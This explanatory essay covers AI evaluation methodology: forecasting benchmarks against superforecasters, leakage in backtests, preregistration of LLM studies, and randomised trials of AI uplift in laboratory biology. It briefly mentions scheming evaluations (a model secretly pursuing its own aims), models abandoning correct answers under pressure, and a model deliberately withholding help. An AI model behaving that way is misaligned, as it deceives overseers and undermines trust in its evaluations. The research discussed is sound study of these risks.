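Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs FutureEval, which gives the major AI models the same simple prompt and has them forecast most of the open questions on the site. FutureEval also includes a tournament every four months, with $50,000 in prizes, for bots that developers have built around one or more models. Some questions require a number or a choice between several outcomes, whereas ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. Ten professional forecasters selected by Metaculus answer about 100 of the questions in each tournament.

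In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus compared the professionals with a team of ten bots, which it chose by their results on the other questions. This limits cherry-picking, because a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the 99 shared questions.

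### The Brier score

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

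Forecasters do best on average by giving their honest opinion. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

Brier scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions. Suppose one person forecasts 100 events that each have a 5% chance, and another forecasts 100 coin tosses. Both give the right probabilities. The first can expect a better score, 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 compared with 0.25, but has shown no more skill.

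Today's models on ForecastBench never answered the questions that superforecasters answered in 2024, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a correction for each question's difficulty. For market questions, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price, read as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 settled market questions from 2024, while the market price scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. A model ranks above them if it beats the market by more than 0.0173 on this year's questions. The comparison works only if a given lead over the market is about equally hard to achieve on both sets of questions.

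Readers can still misinterpret the published numbers. Since March 2026 the institute has converted the scores to an index from 0 to 100, on which a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed. It fell because the conversion depends on the average difficulty of all the questions so far, and the newer questions were harder.

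### Results against ordinary and expert forecasters

In 2024, on the same 200 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. By October 2025 the public had dropped from second to 22nd in the ranking. GPT-4.5 then led the AI models with an adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. The leading AI entry, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. A test of whether it was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same test gave 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The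 tests therefore didn't find a statistically significant difference, but they don't show that the AI entries and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Cassi's system also became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human forecasts were two years old and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone. The age of the forecasts is a weakness, and the institute had listed it among its caveats. The second objection is overstated, because according to Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts for roughly the second half of a nine-day exercise. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

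FutureEval has more recent human forecasts, because its professionals answer the same questions as the bots each season. Its head-to-head score is based on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome, much like the information gain seismologists use. A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) published the latest figures on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

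| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be several points better than the other.

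Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, where bots compete with the site's ordinary users, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such bots, but had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

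Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal it but weaker evidence that they beat it, since the professionals were still slightly ahead in the only one of the two tournaments with up-to-date human forecasts.

### Why tests on past events leak

Live tournaments are slow, so many researchers test models on events that have already happened and try to hide all information from after a chosen date from the models. Earthquake forecasters would call such a test pseudo-prospective at best. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information gets into these tests through search results, training data and the choice of questions.

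A forecasting system usually searches the web, and search engines are bad at restricting results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to the months before October. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize, probably because someone had updated the page. Even correctly dated pages can give hints. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with Covid-19. This is probably because today's search engine ranks old pages using what people later found important.

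The end date of a model's training data is also hard to establish. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but they mean it as a guide for users. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally denied knowing about later events. When researchers told it that the cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. They accept that this may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a possible visit. Testers can avoid the problem by using only events that happen after the model's release.

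A model that knows the date of a test can sometimes work out the answer to a question without forecasting anything. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer in 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

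Writing questions from old news reports creates a different bias, because the questions themselves can reveal the answers. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have asked that before it happened. On one set of yes-or-no questions made from news reports, even simple programs that looked for patterns in the questions were right more than 80% of the time.

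Paleka and colleagues showed that readers can't be sure these leaks didn't inflate a particular claim, but did not prove that the leaks had inflated any. They recommended that testers use live questions for final claims.

### Prices that a model can copy

Live questions prevent these leaks, but a model can still copy other people's forecasts, which users could look up themselves. For each market question, ForecastBench's tournament gives entrants the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

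The price therefore makes a good reference model. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price supplied to them. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The institute's own simple runs scored about 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, both well above that line. Dominus treats their results as significant without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for ranking so high on largely the same data.

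Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the crowd's forecasts and scoring only how much it improves on them. The institute has a separate ranking for models that do not receive market prices, but a model with web access could look them up.

### Correlated questions and slow answers

A tournament with 100 questions may provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated questions would, because one event can settle many of them. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster answering questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster allows for either party winning the November election, while a reckless one treats one party's victory as certain and answers every question accordingly. The reckless forecaster will do extremely well about half the time, and in a contest with many entrants, a reckless forecaster may well finish first.

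If the average correlation between the scores on any two questions is ρ, n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 17. FutureEval's significance tests treat the questions as independent, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the published margins. Repeating the contest each season helps, because different events dominate each time.

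When a test has few questions, luck strongly affects the results, even if the questions are independent. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a lot of random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

Testers also have to wait for the answers. ForecastBench ranks an entry only after 50 days, when the 7-day and 30-day forecasts can be scored but the longer ones cannot. It publishes a preliminary ranking sooner, based on dataset questions alone. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking, but by mid-April three of them had dropped below, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The ten-year forecasts from 2024 can't be scored until 2034, when the models that made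 them will be long out of date.

### Forecasting and other abilities

A model's forecasting score is a poor guide to what else it can do. OpenAI's o3 scored at most about 5% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, while its newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83%. But in the Metaculus forecasting ranking in which all models receive the same prompt, o3 scores 11.27 and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.79. The simple prompt may hold newer models back, and some events are unpredictable for anyone.

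Forecasting skill is somewhat related to general ability. Karger and colleagues found that the 2024 models people preferred also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of −0.68 between Chatbot Arena scores and Brier scores, where lower is better. But much of the recent progress in tournaments may come from the software around the models. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots finished in the top ten.

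Skill on standard questions may not carry over to other kinds of forecasting either. Alexander's main example is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Tournaments can't score such forecasts in the usual way, because nobody will find out what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

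## Registering a test before the model exists

Forecasting tournaments prevent leaks by asking about events that have not happened yet. Most tests of AI models use questions that already have answers, but testers can wait for a new model instead. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers register a complete plan and then run it on the next suitable model released.

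Ordinary pre-registration gives weaker protection in AI than in medicine. A doctor who registers a drug trial can't look at the results first, because the patients haven't taken the drug yet. But anyone can query a released model as often as they like. A researcher could try 50 prompts in private, pick the one that gives the desired answer, and then register a plan to use it. The date on the plan would be genuine, and the study would follow the plan exactly. Other teams might even replicate the result, because the prompt reliably produces it on that model.

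### Running the plan on the next model

Thomas and colleagues' protocol is for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. Researchers develop their method on current models. They then register the prompts, settings, scoring and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the plan on the first eligible model released afterwards. The rule can include a price limit or a minimum benchmark score, but it must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researchers could reject an inconvenient model.

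To see how well this works, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model judged whether people or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed that AI had written none of them. In the second, a model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. A dishonest researcher might want to report many AI-written reviews, or to present lower calories on the second day as proof that a diet programme worked.

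They ran both tasks on 20 models from four companies, using 11 configurations, each a combination of prompt and settings. Some prompts nudged the model towards the desired answer, including one that suggested polished wording could be a sign of AI. A configuration produced a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

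Let H(m, c) be 1 if configuration c gives a false result on model m, and 0 if it does not. The mitigation rate is the share of false results that disappear on the next model:

mitigation rate = #{H(m, c) = 1 and H(next model, c) = 0} / #{H(m, c) = 1 and a next model exists}

If the next model gives no usable output for a configuration, the calculation moves on to the one after it.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
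|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% | 50% |
| Threshold for a false result | 3% | 53% |
| Share of all usable results that were false | 12% | 24% |
| False results that disappeared on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |
| 95% interval | 54–88% | 58–84% |

In the diary task, 27% of the false results carried over to the next model, hardly more than the 24% of all results that were false. A configuration's success on one model was therefore of little use in predicting its success on the next. The protocol still helps a great deal, because it allows the researcher only one attempt. On 15 of the 18 models with usable diary results, at least one of the 11 configurations gave a false result, so a researcher who could try them all would usually find one.

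However, many of these false results were small enough to be chance. Tossing a coin for each of the 100 pairs would select the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. Thomas and colleagues note that a conventional significance test would require 59%, and chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts. Only two diary results reached 59%, and both fell below it on the next model. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often a strong manipulation would carry over to the next model.

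Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be from about 49% to 97%. The registered list of earlier models did not include GPT 5.4, which was very new. Using GPT 5.3 instead would have given five failures out of five, so the choice of GPT 5.4 did not inflate the failure rate.

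The protocol would be of little use if it also hid real effects, so the diaries were resampled to make the second day really lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. The next model detected the effect again about as often as the original model did on resampled data. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited only 14.5 days on average for the next model.

### Plans that carry over, and claims about the model itself

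A dishonest researcher could still register a configuration because it has worked on many models. Thomas and colleagues tried two such strategies, choosing the configuration with the largest false result on the latest model or the one that had succeeded most often so far. The mitigation rate stayed at 60% or above, but some configurations carried over well. In the diary task, a prompt containing a few worked examples gave false results on 8 of the 17 models with usable output, including four in a row.

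Researchers could also register many plans privately and publish only the successful one. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate entries, and that another, the Open Science Framework, makes entries public after a delay. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, has a stricter rule. The evaluators set a total allowance for false positives in advance, and every audit they start, finished or not, uses up part of it.

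The next-model protocol cannot be applied unchanged to claims about what a model can do. The share of 2020 reviews written by AI is the same whichever model does the counting, so a result that disappears on the next model is suspect. But a model's ability to write software may differ from its predecessor's. Registering the prompts and scoring in advance would still prevent testers from adjusting them to suit the new model. However, the developer can test the model privately before its release, so an outsider would have to register the plan. The outsider would also have to keep the questions secret so that the developer could not train on them.

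### PREP-Eval and a test with locked criteria

The PREP-Eval protocol covers tests of AI systems themselves. Carro and colleagues divide an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators register after the third phase, before they collect data, and later add a final report. They can make the registration public or share it only with a review board or another trusted body.

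PREP-Eval does not require the model to be new, so evaluators could run the test first and register it afterwards. Carro and colleagues think public registration discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes that evaluators can't make to a finished study. This deterrent works only if someone reviews the plan. Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical case. These examples show how to fill in the protocol, but not whether using it changes what evaluators find. They advise against using it for very urgent tests, purely exploratory work or well-established routine tests. It is also less suited to uplift studies, such as the registered trials of AI help with dangerous biology, because those measure people as well as the AI system.

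In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of three worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. In one of them, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. The models had to work out the laws, state them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. Before the runs, Zhang fixed the predictions, prompts and marking rules with a cryptographic commitment, which software rechecks whenever someone changes the project. If Zhang finds a mistake in the rules, he corrects it in a new, labelled version and keeps the old one.

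The models passed 6 of 15 attempts in the first world, 6 of 15 in a world based on Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in a world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. In the first world, the laws had to be well organised as well as correct. GPT-5.5 got the laws and predictions right in all five attempts but failed three for poor organisation. Without that requirement, that world's total would have risen from 6 to 9, and GPT-5.5 would have overtaken Claude for first place. Either standard is defensible, but Zhang fixed one in advance, so the results could not influence the choice. The lock does not rule out private trials beforehand, since all three models were already available.

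### Predicting the results before running the test

Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to record, before a run, the performance they expect. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes scoring such predictions. The aim is to find out whether a developer understands its model well enough to predict how it will behave in untested situations.

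In Chan's main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model and submits its test results. The regulator writes more tests of the same kind and describes them to the developer's staff, who work in a monitored setting where they can't run the tests. The staff predict whether the model will succeed at each one. The regulator then runs the tests and compares the results with the predictions. If the predictions are poor, the regulator can demand more testing, impose closer monitoring or block the release.

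Results on one set of tests may not predict results on another. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* compared tests from May 2024 with tests from December. The earlier tests measured abilities thought necessary for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and the later ones measured scheming more directly. As the title indicates, the earlier results only weakly predicted the later ones.

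Chan's scheme needs a reference model. Chan treats 50% accuracy on yes-or-no predictions as close to chance, but a forecaster who always predicted success would score above 50% on any AI model that passes most of the tests. Chan also suggests a better comparison, with the predictions of people who know only basic facts about the AI model, such as its size.

A competition at the 2026 NeurIPS conference tests predictions of this kind. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, entrants submit programs that estimate the probability that a given AI system correctly answered a given question from a hidden benchmark. The organisers calculate Brier scores before the program has seen any of the system's marked answers, and again after it has seen up to 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them. The test is blind but not prospective, because the systems have already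 answered the questions.

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes one entry in which Claude Opus 5.5 guesses a system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions. In trial runs, before seeing any answers, Claude had a Brier score of 0.199, better than the 0.250 from always saying 50%. A developer whose predictions are no better than such guesses has not shown any special understanding of its model.

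Part of this success may come from published results in Claude's training data. On eight benchmarks released after that data ended, Claude ranked pairs of systems correctly only two percentage points more often than a rule that ranks newer systems higher, and the difference could be due to chance. Shan and colleagues did not give Claude sample questions in this check, which may also have lowered its accuracy.

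Asking the model to predict its own behaviour does not help much. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but was 0.28 when the same questions were about AI agents in general.

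Chan accepts that running more tests may be more useful than predicting their results. Penalties could also distort the predictions. If a regulator punished developers more for underestimating a model's dangerous abilities than for overestimating them, developers would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

Medicine offers some evidence about whether registration changes what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded mainly by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered on the public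 site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results, the later success rate might have been similar to the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About 60% of trials in both periods compared the treatment with a placebo, so the later trials did not use tougher comparisons. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change, and they can't separate its effect from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

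Two details in their data further weaken the case for registration. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when the law that created the registry was passed, so they must have been registered some years into the project, perhaps after data collection had begun. Results for deaths from any cause, which researchers can't easily redefine, also became less favourable. Five of the 24 earlier trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that something besides the choice of outcome had changed.

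Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, and only 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome.

### Objections to registration

Registration does little good if researchers depart from their plans without saying so and nobody checks. Departures are common even in careful work. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to different varieties of English, lists eight, including using 287 requests instead of the planned 300. Another was a simpler method for calculating margins of error, and the researchers showed that the planned method gave the same conclusions. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports 147 logged amendments. Few readers will work through a log that long, so the researchers also point out the amendments that affect their hypotheses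 where they are relevant.

Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators who register a test can still explore, as long as they say which analyses they planned. They are replying to some researchers who worry that registration prevents exploration. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, separated its planned and exploratory results. The researchers froze their plan before running it on three models they had set aside for the main test. They later tested two Claude models, reported those results in full as exploratory, and left them out of the main totals.

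A public registry could also draw attention to dangerous research. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online comment, points out that omitting such work may not solve the problem, because a newcomer could notice the gap and guess what belongs there. A researcher who registers an experiment and never publishes it may also reveal that they found something. The commenter suspects that the argument about gaps would count against any clear overview of a field, but still thinks a registry's drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

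Evaluators can avoid some of these risks by registering their plans privately with a trusted body, as PREP-Eval allows. Outsiders then have to rely on that body to report how many plans the evaluators registered and whether they followed them.

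## Randomised trials of AI help with dangerous biology

In many of the heart trials in the previous section, one group of patients received a drug and another a placebo. Safety researchers now measure uplift in a similar way. They let one randomly chosen group of people use AI models, withhold the models from another, and compare the results. The largest such trial in a biology laboratory, published in February 2026, found no significant benefit for beginners, but it could easily have missed a doubling of their success rate.

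### What question-and-answer tests leave out

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Until then, companies could cite their models' lower scores on such tests as evidence of safety. But a high score doesn't show that a beginner could do harm with the model's help.

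Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* why written tests may not show how much AI helps beginners in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a written test can't measure.

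Researchers can study the first problem without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared beginners with and without AI models on computer-based biology tasks. The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The published figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The effect is large, but the participants did no laboratory experiments.

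### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit, ran its laboratory trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

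Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks, using harmless materials. Together, the tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome, which the team registered before participants started, was completing all three core tasks.

An independent statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers that NIST publishes. The team had registered in advance which numbers it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw undetected. Participants knew which group they were in, but the graders and data analysts did not. Two couriers, who took no part in grading or analysis, collected the samples under secret codes. The graders received samples from both groups in mixed batches.

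The team changed two rules after the trial had begun. It cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth, because limits on the materials it supplied made the original mark unrealistic. It also replaced the planned statistical test, which is unreliable when very few people succeed. The team made both changes before the analysts learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen rules to favour one side.

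Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is one success rate divided by the other, was

(4/77) / (5/76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

### Which effects the result excludes

Suppose 1,000 similar beginners attempt the same tasks with only the internet, and 66 succeed. Based on the interval, the number who succeed with AI could be anywhere from about 16 to about 173. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tripling of the success rate, but it doesn't rule out a doubling or a large drop.

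The team had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. The expected ratio of 2.15 is still inside the interval, but the actual counts exclude the expected gain of 21.6 percentage points, because they imply a difference between 10 points worse and 7 points better. The ratio is the relevant measure for concerns about how many attackers succeed, because doubling the success rate would produce twice as many even if most attempts still failed.

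Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

The result still surprised most experts. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome before it was known.

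| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because these forecasts were on record, nobody could claim afterwards that the experts had expected AI to make no difference. Most of the forecasters later re-estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change that is reasonable given how uncertain the result was.

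The trial also produced some signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 79.7% of the regular attenders with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). But the team tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and a simple correction would raise the P value to 0.10.

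The team also combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The main result happens to have the same upper limit, but this estimate is for single tasks. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the registered comparison. A small benefit seems likely, but the trial can't establish its size.

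### Older models and inexperienced users

A null result applies only to the models that participants used. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, so the AI help changed even within the trial. The paper appeared six months after the last session.

The biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND found from the participants' chat transcripts that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The older models also handled badly written questions less well than 2026 models do. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. However, better advice doesn't guarantee success in the lab, and the forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if someone repeated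 the trial in 2026.

Inexperience with AI may also have limited how much the models helped. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, whereas a determined attacker might practise for much longer. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used the models more did no better on cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to check. A model could also deliberately withhold help, but the ordinary mistakes in the transcripts are a simpler explanation.

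METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests are accurate. It accepts that this schedule would not suit models whose release a company can't reverse. If a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, it can't add safeguards after a trial reveals a problem. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the money.

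### Trials that developers run themselves

AI companies also conduct uplift trials, usually on written work. In January 2024 OpenAI published one with 50 biology experts and 50 students, some of whom used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than other students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic found a larger effect in a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with PhD-level training wrote plans for a virology task. Those with the model earned 64% of the available marks and those with only the internet earned 37%, though none of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic had earlier reported two uplift trials in the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6.

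The results are hard to compare with Active Site's because the participants and tasks differed. Experts can recognise a bad answer, and a written plan doesn't have to work in a laboratory. Anthropic's result is therefore compatible with a null result among beginners.

The trials also differ in who controlled them. Active Site published its registration, analysis plan and code. It had some ties to the industry, since AI companies' staff advised on the design and one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but funders had no authority over the design. In the companies' own trials, the developer chooses the task, reports the scores and decides what they mean for the model's release.

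Since October 2024 Anthropic's policy has not specified in advance which tests will decide whether a model is dangerous, so even a carefully randomised trial may have little guaranteed influence on that decision. The company argues that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. Those concerns are reasonable, but the policy lets the company decide, after seeing a result, how much it counts.

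### Capability thresholds as criteria set in advance

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. Anthropic introduced such thresholds in September 2023. If a company defines them precisely, they can settle beforehand what a result will mean, as the magnitude and time limits do in an earthquake prediction.

The definitions leave a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use them, but doesn't give a number for "significantly". Even if Active Site's estimate of 1.42-fold uplift were exactly right, readers could still disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

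A company could instead choose a margin before the trial. For example, it might treat a model as below the threshold only if the whole 95% interval for uplift is below a twofold increase. The Active Site result would not meet this standard, since its interval extends to 2.62. This rule would also give the company a reason to pay for a large trial, because a small one would almost never produce a narrow enough interval.

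Anthropic followed similar logic, without a number, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which includes filters against dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed these measures. The tests listed in its *System card* (2025) included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests, and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard.

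The policy required the company to strengthen its safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle null results, because a trial too small to settle the matter leads to more caution. It also meant that safeguards were in place before Active Site's trial, which included Opus 4, had started.

The precaution did not settle whether the model was dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

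### Thresholds rewritten after results

Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times. In October 2024 it downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatic safeguards. In 2026 it twice reworded the definition of a dramatic acceleration in AI research. The most important change for biology, which took effect on 26 May 2026, concerned new kinds of weapons rather than known ones.

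The earlier threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could manage without one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called this a clarification and said its past arguments for why models fell short would still hold. But in its own list of policy changes, Anthropic used the word "revises" for the change to the threshold. Critics consider the new threshold higher, and they seem to be right about expertise, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist.

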